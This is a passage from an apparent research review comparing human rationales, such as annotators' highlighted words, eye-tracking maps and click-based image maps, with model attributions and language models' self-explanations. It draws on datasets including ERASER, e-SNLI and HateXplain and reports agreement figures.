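Some of the disagreement between datasets, and between annotators, comes from the instructions, most clearly from whether annotators must mark all the evidence or only enough of it. DeYoung and colleagues collected exhaustive rationales for some texts whose original annotators did not have to mark everything. In the movie reviews, the marked share of the text was 7.5 per cent in the original validation set and 19.1 per cent in the exhaustive one. The exhaustive annotators marked more passages per review (about 12 instead of 8) and longer ones (12.8 tokens instead of 6.6). In Evidence Inference, the share rose from 1.4 to 4.5 per cent. The passages were slightly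 shorter, but there were about five per question instead of one or two.

These shares limit how far people with different instructions can agree. Suppose one annotator marks 19.1 per cent of a review and another marks 7.5 per cent, all within what the first marked. They do not disagree about any piece of evidence, yet their F1 is 0.56 and their kappa is 0.51, lower than any kappa in the ERASER table. With the shares for Evidence Inference, the F1 would be 0.47. An attribution method that found all the evidence would also score lower against a reference that contains only enough evidence to support the label.

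*Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard, 2023) used two different instructions for marking rationales. For sentences that express a sentiment, people marked all the words that supported their chosen label. For common-sense questions from CoS-E, they marked a word if removing it would make them less confident in their answer, an instruction meant to produce short, precise rationales. The CoS-E rationales were nevertheless the longest, at 33.0 per cent of the words, compared with 31.9 and 29.6 per cent in the two sentiment datasets. Because the tasks also differed, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the instruction. Jakobsen and colleagues suspect that the questions lacked a clear motivation for any one answer.

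Examples in the instructions may influence people more than the rules do. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, examined 14 benchmarks for which crowdworkers had written test items, mostly questions. In each set of instructions, they looked for the most common word pattern among the examples. On average, 72.7 per cent of the examples followed it, and so did 60.5 per cent of the items that crowdworkers then wrote. For questions about how long events last, every example contained "how long", and so did 87.6 per cent of the collected questions. In two of the benchmarks, the pattern was substantially less frequent in items written without examples. Marking words leaves less freedom than writing questions, so the effect may differ in size. But an annotator who sees only adjectives highlighted in the examples could easily conclude that the researchers want adjectives.

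More detailed guidelines do not reliably improve agreement. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) reviews earlier work on labelling in which guidelines with different amounts of detail led to significantly different labels, and more detail did not necessarily help. *The FIGNEWS Shared Task on News Media Narratives* (2024) describes a competition in which teams wrote their own guidelines for annotating news. The organisers checked the guidelines for eight features, such as examples and advice on ambiguous cases. One team whose guidelines had seven features reached a kappa of 0.29, while another with four reached 0.64. These kappas measure agreement on labels, and the news items are hard to judge, so the figures do not apply directly to agreement on which words to mark.

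Agreement can also be high because annotators saw the same suggestions. In *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019), some annotators saw automatic suggestions and others did not. The suggestions increased agreement in one of the two domains. Both domains showed signs that the suggestions had biased the annotations, and in one the bias persisted after the suggestions stopped. If researchers show annotators a model's highlights to save time, the resulting "human" reference will partly reflect the model.

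### Who the annotators are

Jakobsen and colleagues also tested whether rationales depend on the annotator's background. They recruited six groups: Black, Latino and White annotators, each split into people under 36 and over 37. One person from each group labelled each of 1,243 texts and marked the evidence. After exclusions, 744 annotators remained, with about ten texts each.

Most rationale datasets supply the correct label and ask people to justify it. Jakobsen and colleagues let people choose the label, because explaining somebody else's choice is error-prone. All six people chose the same label for only 522 of the texts, or 42 per cent. The share was 58 per cent for SST-2 (sentences from film reviews), 44 per cent for DynaSent (sentences from customer reviews) and 32 per cent for the common-sense questions. Supplying the label hides this disagreement and probably makes rationales look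 more uniform than they would if people chose the label themselves.

The comparison of rationales used only the 522 texts with a unanimous label, to keep disagreement about labels separate from disagreement about rationales. People still marked different words. On the sentiment texts, the rationales of young Black annotators overlapped least with those of the other groups, while White annotators' rationales were on average closer to everyone else's. Agreement was lowest on the common-sense questions. One of them asks where you would find people standing in a line outside, and the preferred answer is a bus depot. Someone might choose it because of "people standing", "a line outside", or the whole phrase.

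Each text had only one annotator from each group, so the design cannot measure how well two young Black annotators, or two older White ones, agree with each other. It therefore cannot show how large the group differences are compared with ordinary differences between individuals. Each group also had only 26 to 50 people per dataset, so a few careless annotators could lower its average. Ethnicity was hard to define, since many people whom the recruitment platform listed as Latino described themselves as White in the survey. Jakobsen and colleagues replaced participants with such mismatches.

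Models' scores also depended on which group of annotators they were compared with. Across 16 models, the average F1 between the words picked by layer-wise relevance propagation and the human rationales was 0.29. The gap between the best-matching and worst-matching group averaged 0.054, nearly a fifth of that score. On the sentiment texts, the models mostly matched older annotators better than younger ones. However, the models' agreement with every group was near chance, because people marked about 30 per cent of the words and a random choice of the same number would also score close to 0.3.

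### Where different people look

Gaze recordings don't depend on how a request for rationales is worded, but people still differ in where they look. De Haas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2019), in *Individual differences in visual salience vary along semantic dimensions*, found that much of this variation is systematic, although theories of visual attention have usually treated it as noise that limits how well gaze can be predicted. People's tendencies to look at faces, text, food, moving objects and objects that someone is touching differed up to two- or threefold, starting with the first eye movement after a picture appeared.

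These tendencies are stable from one set of pictures to another. *Active vision is linked to category selectivity in the individual brain* measured the gaze of 102 people and compared odd-numbered pictures with even-numbered ones. The share of viewing time a person spent on faces correlated at 0.95 between the two halves, and the share spent on text at 0.88. The person who looked most at text spent 2.16 times as large a share of viewing time on it as the person who looked least. People who looked more at faces tended to look less at text, with a correlation of −0.52. People differ even more in how much they look at finer details such as eyes. In *Individual differences in looking at persons in scenes*, the tendency to look at faces varied about twofold among 103 people, and the tendency to look at eyes about tenfold.

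People's gaze habits are distinctive enough to identify them. *Detection of Idiosyncratic Gaze-Fingerprint Signatures in Humans* reports identification rates of 52 to 63 per cent, compared with 1 to 2 per cent by chance, in samples of 105 and 46 adults who viewed 700 pictures.

Haskins, Packard and Robertson (2026), in *Conceptual priorities shape individual gaze patterns during naturalistic visual attention*, asked what these individual patterns consist of. At Dartmouth College, 61 people wore virtual-reality headsets and explored 100 real scenes, such as a car workshop and an airport, for 16 seconds each. Their conference abstract of the same title (Haskins, Packard and Robertson, 2025) reports that participants were about 21 years old on average and were told to look around "naturally, like you would in daily life". The researchers divided each scene into tiles and had online raters describe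 them. They then predicted how much a person would look at each tile from its position, the features that a vision model extracted, and the features that a language model extracted from the descriptions. They tested every prediction on a scene left out of training.

Haskins and colleagues found that a model trained on a person's own gaze predicted that person's gaze slightly but reliably better than one trained on the group's average gaze. With position and visual features, the correlation between predicted and actual gaze was 0.20 for the personal model and 0.19 for the group model. Adding language features raised the personal model's correlation to 0.22. After they removed what the group model could predict, the correlation was 0.04 for people's own models and 0.03 for other people's. When they tested 26 of the participants again after seven to nine days with 40 new scenes, the correlations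 were 0.03 and 0.02. The individual patterns therefore lasted at least a week, but they explain only a small part of where somebody looks. The participants had no task. Someone who must classify a picture has less freedom to follow personal interests, so the differences may be smaller in studies that compare gaze with a classifier's heatmap.

*Detection, Inspection, Return* reports that fixation maps shared between 86 and 94 per cent of their variance across observers. This and the evidence of individuality can both be true if the maps pool many people. Suppose each person's map is a shared pattern plus independent personal deviations, and any two people's maps correlate at 0.30. The averages of two separate groups of k people then correlate at k × 0.30 ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × 0.30). For groups of 50 this is 0.96, or 91 per cent shared variance, although two individuals share only 9 per cent. Averaging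 had the same effect in the study at Dartmouth, where the combined features predicted the group's average gaze with a correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.22 for individuals.

Readers' eye movements also differ with language and skill. *Personalization of Saliency Estimation* (Yu and Clark, 2017) describes recordings of Dutch-English bilinguals who read half of a novel in their first language and half in their second. They made more fixations in the second language, with shorter jumps between them. Because the same people read in both languages, the difference cannot come from their personalities or eyesight. It resembles the difference between children and adults reading in their own language. Dividing each word's reading time by the reader's total removes a general slowdown, but it leaves any extra time that a second-language reader spends on unfamiliar words.

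Experience also affects how people view pictures. According to *Protracted development of gaze behaviour*, the share of time people spend looking at text in scenes grows until their twenties, possibly because they read more and better. Yu and Clark also found that a gaze predictor trained on people of many ages predicted young children's gaze poorly. Gaze data from university students, such as the participants at Dartmouth, may therefore be a poor standard for other age groups.

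### Combining several people

Researchers usually need one score for a model even when they have data from many people, and every way of producing that score loses some information. Suppose five people answer "bus depot" to the question about the line outside, but three mark "people standing" and two mark "line outside".

A majority vote keeps "people standing" and discards "line outside". A model that relied on "line outside" would score 0, even though two of the five people gave that reason. If two people give one reason, two give a separate one and the fifth gives a third, no word has a majority and the rationale is empty.

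A soft average gives each word the share of people who marked it, here 0.6 for "people" and "standing" and 0.4 for "line" and "outside". It keeps the minority's evidence but doesn't show which words people marked together. The values would be the same if two people had marked all four words, one had marked only "people standing" and two had marked nothing. Averaged reading times have the same problem, since a moderate value can mean that everyone paused briefly or that a few people paused for a long time.

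Scoring the model against each person separately preserves the individual rationales until the researchers average the scores. A model that marks "people standing" gets an F1 of 1 against three people and 0 against two, an average of 0.60. A model that marks all four words gets 0.67 against everyone, so it scores higher even though none of the five people gave that rationale. Using only the best match for each text would reward agreement with any one person, but the score would rise with every added annotator, even if the model marked words at random.

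Jakobsen and colleagues scored models against each demographic group separately. This shows which groups a model matches, which a pooled average would hide. However, the method treats people within a group as interchangeable and requires many more annotations.

Reporting the human ceiling alongside a model's score puts the score in context, but a model can exceed the ceiling. For the question about the bus depot, four of the ten pairs of people marked the same words and six marked no words in common, so their average F1 is 0.40. Both models score higher than this because they match common rationales, while some of the people gave a rarer one.

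Comparing a model with averaged gaze can put its score much further above the ceiling. When individuals' gaze maps correlate at 0.30 with one another, one person's map correlates at 0.54 with the average of 50 others. A model that captured the shared pattern perfectly and nothing else would correlate at 0.55 with an individual's map and 0.98 with the average. The fair ceiling for the 0.98 is therefore one person's correlation with the average of the others (0.54), not the correlation between two individuals (0.30).

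A ceiling based on human agreement also treats people's stable habits as noise, as the older theories of gaze did. A single figure for a dataset doesn't show how much agreement varies from text to text. In CoS-E, the average kappa of 0.619 has a standard deviation of 0.308, so people agreed almost completely on some questions and hardly at all on others. A model's low score means little on questions where people's marks barely overlap.

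## Words marked by annotators compared with text-model explanations

The words that annotators mark depend on a project's rules as well as on their own judgement, as e-SNLI shows. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) created *e-SNLI* mainly to collect written explanations. They showed 6,325 online workers a premise, a hypothesis and the correct label. The workers first highlighted the words they considered essential, then wrote an explanation that had to reuse at least half of those words and add some others. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) therefore calls the highlights a side product. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a longer account of how e-SNLI came about, suggests using the highlights to train or evaluate attention. ERASER uses only the highlights.

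The rules for highlighting depended on the label. Workers had to highlight at least one word in the premise if it implied the hypothesis, and at least one in each sentence if the two contradicted each other. For neutral pairs, where the premise neither implied nor contradicted the hypothesis, Camburu and colleagues let workers highlight only the hypothesis, to stress that the relation runs in one direction and to stop workers from confusing the two sentences.

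In one neutral pair, the premise describes a laughing child in a swing with a woman standing behind her, and the hypothesis is "A young mother is playing with her daughter in a swing." The worker explained that "child" does not imply "daughter" and "woman" does not imply "mother". All four words are part of this reason, but the rules allowed highlights only on "mother" and "daughter", so an attribution that also scored "child" and "woman" highly would lose precision.

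The same rule can make a model that ignores the premise look better than it is. Camburu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a classifier that saw only the hypothesis labelled 67 per cent of pairs correctly, because words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" often indicate the label. For neutral pairs, all of that classifier's attributions would fall in the hypothesis, where all the human marks are, although it never compared the two sentences.

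The label also affected how complete the explanations had to be. For implications, workers had to justify every part of the hypothesis missing from the premise, while one reason was enough for the other two labels. Camburu and colleagues checked 1,000 explanations by hand and found errors in 19.6 per cent of those for implications, compared with 7.3 per cent for neutral pairs and 9.4 per cent for contradictions. Workers saved time by giving one reason where several were needed. The highlights probably have similar gaps, since workers built their explanations from them.

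### The seven datasets of ERASER

ERASER's datasets differ in the length of the marked passages as well as in the length of the texts:

| Dataset | What the model decides | Examples | Sentences per text | Average marked passage | All evidence marked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Whether a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome | 9,889 | 156 | 40 tokens | For a subset |
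| BoolQ | Yes or no, from a Wikipedia article | 10,661 | 175 | 107 tokens | For a subset |
| Movie reviews | Positive or negative | 2,000 | 37 | 7 tokens | In the test set |
| FEVER | Whether a text supports or refutes a claim | 110,190 | 12 | 28 tokens | Mostly |
| MultiRC | Whether a proposed answer is true | 32,091 | 15 | 23 tokens | Mostly |
| CoS-E | One of five answers | 10,917 | – | 8 tokens | Mostly |
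| e-SNLI | How two sentences are related | 568,939 | – | 2 tokens | Mostly |

Annotators marked roughly whole sentences in Evidence Inference, FEVER and MultiRC, and passages of about five sentences in BoolQ. They marked phrases in the movie reviews and CoS-E, and single words or pairs of words in e-SNLI. "Mostly" means that DeYoung and colleagues judged the marks in four datasets to be more or less exhaustive by default. This is doubtful for e-SNLI, where annotators needed only one reason for two of the three labels.

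In MultiRC, annotators marked sentences for each question, not for each answer. Each question has several proposed answers, some true and some false, and DeYoung and colleagues made each answer a separate example with the same marked sentences. An attribution that correctly showed different evidence for accepting one answer and rejecting another could not match the marks in both cases.

### Models that select their evidence

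Lei and colleagues proposed a design in 2016 in which one network selects tokens and a second predicts the label from those tokens alone. DeYoung and colleagues trained this model once with labels only and once with human marks as well. They also tested two pipelines that used human marks in training and learned selection and prediction separately. One was built from small recurrent networks and the other from BERT, a pretrained transformer.

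The table gives each model's token F1. The last column gives an approximate baseline, the F1 from selecting the entire text. If people mark a share p of the tokens, selecting every token has precision p and recall 1, so its F1 is 2p ÷ (1 + p). The shares come from the validation data, and for the movie reviews from the exhaustively marked part.

| Dataset | Lei model, labels only | Lei model, with marks | Recurrent pipeline | BERT pipeline | Entire text |
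|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.123 | 0.468 | 0.03 |
| BoolQ | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.127 | 0.134 | 0.13 |
| Movie reviews | 0.322 | 0.285 | 0.139 | 0.145 | 0.32 |
| FEVER | 0.000 | 0.234 | 0.523 | 0.812 | 0.36 |
| MultiRC | 0.000 | 0.456 | 0.140 | 0.412 | 0.31 |
| CoS-E | 0.000 | 0.331 | – | 0.519 | 0.43 |
| e-SNLI | 0.379 | 0.692 | – | 0.701 | 0.41 |

Training on human marks raised the Lei model's F1 against those marks on e-SNLI from 0.379 to 0.692. Without this training, the model's selected words matched the human marks slightly less well than selecting every word would have. Its label F1 changed little, from 0.903 without the marks to 0.917 with them, so the model could predict labels well from words that people would not have marked. The BERT pipeline's selections matched the human marks best, but its label F1 was only 0.733.

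Adding annotators' marks to training lowered the Lei model's token F1 only on the movie reviews, where its F1 over spans rose from 0.012 to 0.124. The model trained on labels alone found hardly any of the phrases that people marked, and its token F1 of 0.322 is what selecting the entire review would give. On BoolQ, no model did noticeably better than selecting everything. DeYoung and colleagues report that the Lei model's selection collapsed on MultiRC and CoS-E when trained on labels alone, so some of the zeros reflect failed training and are not evidence about attribution.

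The clearest success is the BERT pipeline, which scored an F1 of 0.812 on FEVER, close to the human ceiling of 0.871. Both the pipeline and the annotators chose whole sentences, which makes agreement easier.

### Graded scores

DeYoung and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers, which read the whole text, and scored every token using attention, gradients and LIME. The next table gives the AUPRC of these scores against the human marks. The values in brackets are rescaled so that random scores get 0 and a perfect ranking gets 1.

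| Dataset | Attention | Gradients | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.506 (0.50) | 0.016 (0.00) | 0.014 (0.00) |
| BoolQ | 0.525 (0.49) | 0.072 (0.00) | 0.073 (0.00) |
| Movie reviews | 0.417 (0.21) | 0.385 (0.17) | 0.280 (0.03) |
| FEVER | 0.235 (−0.01) | 0.232 (−0.02) | 0.291 (0.06) |
| MultiRC | 0.244 (0.07) | 0.224 (0.05) | 0.208 (0.03) |
| CoS-E | 0.606 (0.03) | 0.585 (−0.02) | 0.544 (−0.12) |
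| e-SNLI | 0.395 (0.06) | 0.416 (0.09) | 0.513 (0.24) |

Attention has the highest score on five of the seven datasets, and LIME on FEVER and e-SNLI. Attention's lead is large only on the two datasets with the longest texts. These texts were too long for BERT, so DeYoung and colleagues used an older recurrent network. On BoolQ, that network had a label F1 of 0.471 for yes-or-no answers, about what tossing a coin would achieve. Its attention ranked the passages that people marked far above the rest of the article, but the network evidently could not use them to answer. A high agreement score therefore does not show that a model used the evidence well.

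On the other five datasets, the best method scores 3% to 24% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Text length doesn't explain which method scores highest. LIME did best on e-SNLI, where the texts have 16 tokens, and worst on CoS-E, where they have 28.

The attention in these classifiers also differs from the attention inside a transformer. It is a single layer of weights over the outputs of a recurrent network, and the input affects the label only through that layer. The ranking may not carry over to models with dozens of layers and many heads in each.

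### Hate speech

For *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020), three people labelled each of 20,148 posts from the social networks Twitter and Gab as hateful, offensive or normal. If the majority chose "hateful" or "offensive", two or three people, not always those who had chosen that label, highlighted the words that justified it. They highlighted about 5.5 tokens per post, and posts had 23.4 on average. Normal posts have no highlights, so the data cannot show whether a model's basis for labelling a post normal is sound.

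Mathew and colleagues collected the posts by searching for words from lists used in earlier hate speech research, which makes the highlights easier to predict. The three content words that people highlighted most often in hateful posts occur in 30 per cent of those posts, and the corresponding figure for offensive posts is 47 per cent. A fixed list of slurs might therefore match the highlights fairly well while ignoring context, and it would be a more demanding baseline than random words.

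Models that classified the posts very well still did not score high on agreement with the annotators' highlights. BERT also misclassified one hateful post as offensive, even though LIME's top words for BERT included several that they had highlighted.

Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, repeated the comparison with a BERT model trained on the highlights. Its attention reached a token F1 of 0.411, compared with roughly 0.38 for selecting every word, and a span F1 of 0.120. The annotators also disagreed considerably about the highlights, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 (like kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement).

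How researchers merge the highlights can matter more than the model. Muscato and colleagues also used 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians, each marked by two experts. They trained a model's attention once on the majority marks and once on every word that either expert had marked. Span F1 was 0.716 with the majority marks and 0.321 with all the marked words, while accuracy stayed at 0.90. On HateXplain, the same change lowered span F1 only from 0.539 to 0.484.

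*Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) compares four attribution methods on HateXplain and on BullySent, a set of shorter, noisier posts that often mix languages. Attention had the highest IoU on both, whether the researchers kept a fixed number of words or all words above a threshold. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients as the input changes step by step from a blank to the real text, came second, and LIME came last. But the researchers aimed to align models with human rationales during training, which would have given attention an advantage if the training acted on the attention weights. In ERASER's e-SNLI scores, by contrast, LIME was far ahead of attention, so these results don't show that either method matches people better in general.

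### Asking why one label and not another

Most projects study why a text has its label, but they could instead study why it has that label rather than another. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) argues that people naturally explain things in this second way. For example, the reasons for calling someone a dentist rather than an accountant differ from the reasons for calling them a dentist rather than a surgeon. If so, ordinary attributions might agree poorly with human marks because the two explain different things.

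Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, tested this on 100 short biographies of psychologists, surgeons, nurses, dentists and physicians. Three people marked each biography in each setting. They marked the words that showed why the person was described as, say, a surgeon in the ordinary setting, and as a surgeon rather than a physician in the contrastive setting.

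People marked an average of eight words in the ordinary setting and four in the contrastive one. For a surgeon specialising in the head and neck, they marked "medical degree" only in the ordinary setting, since it doesn't distinguish surgeons from physicians. Agreement between the two settings was about as high as agreement within each, with a kappa of 0.40 to 0.73 depending on the occupation. This is high for rationales of such different lengths. If one person marks eight words in a 60-word biography and another marks four of those eight, their kappa is only 0.63. The contrastive marks therefore seem to be mostly a subset of the ordinary ones.

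Eberle and colleagues compared two kinds of model attribution. An ordinary attribution traces the score of the predicted label, y(label), back to the input. A contrastive one traces the difference y(label) − y(alternative), so the contribution of a word that supports both labels equally cancels out. For three families of models (RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5), they kept as many of the words with the highest attribution scores as people had marked, and calculated kappa between the two sets of words. In most cases, the kappa values for the two kinds of attribution differed by no more than 0.06, whichever question people had answered.

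The two kinds of attribution still differed, with a rank correlation of only 0.48 for the medium-sized T5 model, compared with 0.88 for RoBERTa. Two attributions can order the words quite differently and still match the annotators' choices about equally well, because the comparison considers only which words rank highest.

In tasks with two labels, contrastive and non-contrastive attributions differ little, because evidence for "positive" is already evidence against "negative". On film reviews, their top words agreed with a kappa of 0.99. Their kappa with the words annotators marked was 0.46 on film reviews and 0.41 on customer reviews.

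Agreement depended heavily on how obvious the evidence was. Every dentist's biography contained specialised words such as "dental", and annotators always marked them. Only half of the physicians' biographies contained "medical" or "medicine". Annotators agreed with one another most on dentists and least on physicians, and the largest RoBERTa model also classified dentists best and physicians worst. High average agreement may therefore mainly reflect how many of a dataset's texts contain such obvious words.

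The most informative disagreement was over gendered words. In the data, 85 per cent of surgeons were men and 91 per cent of nurses were women. People never marked gendered words as evidence for an occupation, but these words were often among the five ranked highest in a model's explanation, most of all for GPT-2. Eberle and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain GPT-2's lower agreement with people. If the attributions are right, GPT-2 used gender as a shortcut, much as the skin-disease classifier used lips and hair.

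### Language models that name the words themselves

Researchers can ask a chatbot which words mattered. They can then compare its reply, called a self-explanation, with the words annotators marked, just as they would compare an attribution.

In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) compared both kinds of explanation with the words people had marked in 300 examples from e-SNLI, 300 from FEVER and the 100 biographies. They gave five language models the correct label for each example and asked for the words that supported it, requesting the same number of words as people had marked. For the three open models, they also calculated attention, gradients and gradient times input. They then fine-tuned these three models (trained them further on labelled examples) on each task and repeated the comparison.

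The table gives the F1 against human marks. The attribution columns show the best score from the three methods, which slightly favours attribution because there was only one attempt at self-explanation.

| Model | e-SNLI: named by model | e-SNLI: attribution | FEVER: named by model | FEVER: attribution | Biographies: named by model | Biographies: attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
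| – fine-tuned | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| – fine-tuned | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| – fine-tuned | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.46 | – | 0.34 | – | 0.54 | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.53 | – | 0.43 | – | 0.61 | – |
| Random words | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

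Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that attributions usually match the words people marked more closely than the words a model names itself do. This was true for five of the nine combinations of open model and dataset before fine-tuning and for seven afterwards. On the biographies, however, the words the models named were the closer match for all three models before fine-tuning.

On FEVER, the open models' self-explanations agreed with human annotators less than random words did, partly because the models did not always follow instructions. Some returned the wrong number of words or words that were not in the text, which a random selection never does. The scores therefore partly measure how well the models follow instructions. Even the best attributions on FEVER scored at most 0.07 above random.

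Before fine-tuning, the open models labelled only 31 to 38 per cent of the e-SNLI pairs correctly, close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing among three labels. Attributions can reveal little sensible evidence when a model cannot do the task. On FEVER, agreement between gradient times input and human marks rose with accuracy over the ten rounds of fine-tuning, with correlations from 0.70 to 0.97. Self-explanations showed no such trend. On e-SNLI, the F1 between Llama 3's self-explanations and the human marks fell from 0.43 to 0.30 as its labels improved.

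Longer texts and other languages make the comparison harder. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) asked models to explain only their correct answers, except in claim verification, where the models chose the evidence first. The current version tests four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Mistral.

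The sentiment task used sentences from English film reviews, some of them also translated into Danish and Italian. Agreement between the models' words and the human marks, measured by kappa, was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. It was lower for Mistral in Danish (0.32) and Italian (0.31) and for Gemma in Danish (0.33). Mistral still classified the sentiment of the translated sentences well, with a macro F1 (which weighs the classes equally) of 96 to 97 per cent, but it often named different words from those that native speakers marked.

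The second task was to find signs of forced labour in news articles averaging 945 tokens. Depending on the model, kappa ranged from 0.21 to 0.48 for excessive overtime, 0.27 to 0.41 for physical and sexual violence, 0.19 to 0.27 for abusive working and living conditions, and 0.12 to 0.17 for abuse of vulnerability. The first two signs have distinctive keywords such as "hours" and "violence", while the marks for the other two contain mostly general words such as "workers" and "labour". Two people who both marked 100 of the articles had an average IoU of 0.73, so high agreement was possible on this task.

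In claim verification, three models had kappas of 0.12 to 0.18 with the human annotations, and Gemma had 0.24. The three annotators, who were instructed in person, had an average kappa of only 0.36 with one another. One claim, "The polar bear population has been growing", gives no place or period, and some of the Wikipedia statements offered as evidence refer to different periods or mention only bears. Gemma's kappa is low, but it is two thirds of the annotators' own. This comparison favors Gemma because it includes only the statements that the model classified correctly.

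Brandl and Eberle also calculated layer-wise relevance propagation and gradient times input for the sentiment and forced-labour tasks. These attributions often gave the most weight to tokens that no annotator would mark, such as the technical marker at the start of every input. In the news articles, they gave high weight to "Reuters", "CNN", dates and the "By" before a reporter's name. The models' own choices were more like the human ones. Among the most influential tokens in the articles, common function words made up 34 to 39 per cent of the human selections, 35 to 38 per cent of the models' selections and 12 to 25 per cent of the attributions. However, people marked what had happened to someone ("She told me"), while models tended to select organisations, places and figures.

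Low agreement between an attribution and human marks can therefore have a trivial cause. A language model needs its opening marker to process any text, so a method that scores the marker highly may be right about the model. Researchers who want to know which words of the article mattered have to leave such tokens out before they compare the two.

The two studies also got different results when they removed the words each explanation selected. Fayyaz and colleagues found that, after fine-tuning, removing the words selected by attributions affected the model more than removing those selected by self-explanations. Brandl and Eberle found the opposite for the first few words removed, but they removed the self-explained words in the order that did the most damage, an advantage the attributions did not have.

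### Closed models

The table from Fayyaz and colleagues has no attributions for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Companies that sell access to closed models don't provide gradients or attention weights, so most attribution methods cannot run. LIME and SHAP work with any model, as *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) notes, but they need many paid requests, while a self-explanation needs only one. This pushes comparisons on the most capable models towards self-explanations, regardless of their quality.

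The main drawback of self-explanations is that they are further text from the same model, whereas attributions are calculated from the computation that produced the answer, even if they may describe it badly. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its prediction, without access to information about that process. On this view, GPT-4 may match human marks so well because it was trained on a great deal of human writing and can predict which words people cite as reasons. It could name "surgical" as the evidence for a surgeon even if its label had depended on the pronoun "his". An attribution can help to reveal this in an open model, as it did for GPT-2, but this check is not available for a closed model. Mistral did include "His" in its list for one surgeon, but the list alone cannot show whether the word had any influence on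 the label.

Another difficulty is that models may have memorised the data. Brandl and Eberle assume that most current models saw the English film reviews during training. The annotators' marks for these reviews are also public, so models may have seen those too. Outsiders cannot check this for a closed model because they cannot inspect its training data.

Self-explanations also contain less information than attributions. A list of words has no ranking unless the prompt asks for one, and its length depends on the prompt. On FEVER, GPT-4's F1 was 0.29 when Fayyaz and colleagues let it choose how many words to name, and 0.43 when they specified the number that humans had marked. That difference is larger than the one between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 with the same prompt. Both models are versions from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to current models.

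Some comparisons don't use words marked by annotators. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) turns attributions into sentences and compares them with a model's own explanations to see which better helps someone predict the model's behavior. This method still requires a model with accessible attributions.

Researchers can check counterfactual self-explanations using only the model's outputs. They ask the model to change a text just enough to reverse its own decision, then give it the edited text to see whether the decision changes. The edited words are the claimed evidence for the original decision. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models succeeded in reversing their decisions more often, and that their edits fell more often on words that people had marked. However, when the prompt guided the model with a rationale, the edits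 became smaller and closer to the human marks but reversed the decision less often.

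## Image regions people mark or look at compared with heatmaps

The image region that seems to matter depends on whether people draw it, click on it, uncover it or look at it, because a photograph has no units like the words an annotator can mark as exact evidence in a text. A heatmap can therefore match the human map produced by one method but not the map produced by another.

### Drawing, clicking, uncovering and looking

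Many image collections already include an outline of each object, so outlines are the easiest reference to obtain for comparison with a heatmap. But an outline of a dog shows only where the dog is, and it gives the tail the same weight as the face, although the face does more to identify the animal.

Mohseni and colleagues had online workers draw loops around the informative parts of 1,000 photographs from PASCAL VOC and 100 from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. In pictures of living things, the workers favoured faces. The researchers then cut away everything outside the object's exact outline to remove the effects of unsteady hands, but this also removed any background that workers had marked on purpose. The resulting maps can't show that water helps to identify a boat, and a heatmap that highlights the water counts as wrong when compared with them.

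In the game Clicktionary, one person clicks on the parts of a picture that they think identify the object. The clicked parts appear on a blank canvas, and a second person tries to name the object as quickly as possible. ClickMe works the same way, except that a convolutional network called VGG16 replaces the second person. A pixel's importance is the probability that a player clicked it.

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) used both games. Players again preferred animals' faces, and for tools they chose the working part, such as the blade of a shovel. ClickMe covers 196,499 images and Clicktionary only 200, but Fel and colleagues consider the smaller set more reliable. ClickMe players may also learn to click on what helps VGG16, which may differ from what helps a person.

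Das and colleagues set a similar task with an imagined partner. They gave workers the answer to a question about a blurred picture and asked them to sharpen as little of the picture as possible while still letting somebody else find the answer. Workers who did not know the answer often stopped too early. Someone counting the players in a picture might sharpen a patch with two of them, answer "2" and never find the third. Giving workers the answer prevents this, but the map then shows how they would justify an answer rather than how they would look for one.

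*A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025) points out that any strokes over irrelevant regions add noise. There is also no single correct map. If a region containing the cat is enough to answer "What animal is in the picture?", every larger region around it is also enough.

Eye-tracking results depend on what people are doing, even though viewers don't deliberately mark anything. Yang, Zheng and colleagues, in *HSI* (2022), tracked the gaze of 20 people looking at 160 pictures, each with one main kind of object, such as a harp or a snail. In one session, they looked freely at each picture for five seconds. In another, they saw the same pictures with a label and typed an explanation of why the label fitted. They concentrated on a few features when explaining the label, and looked more often at things unrelated to the object when viewing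 freely.

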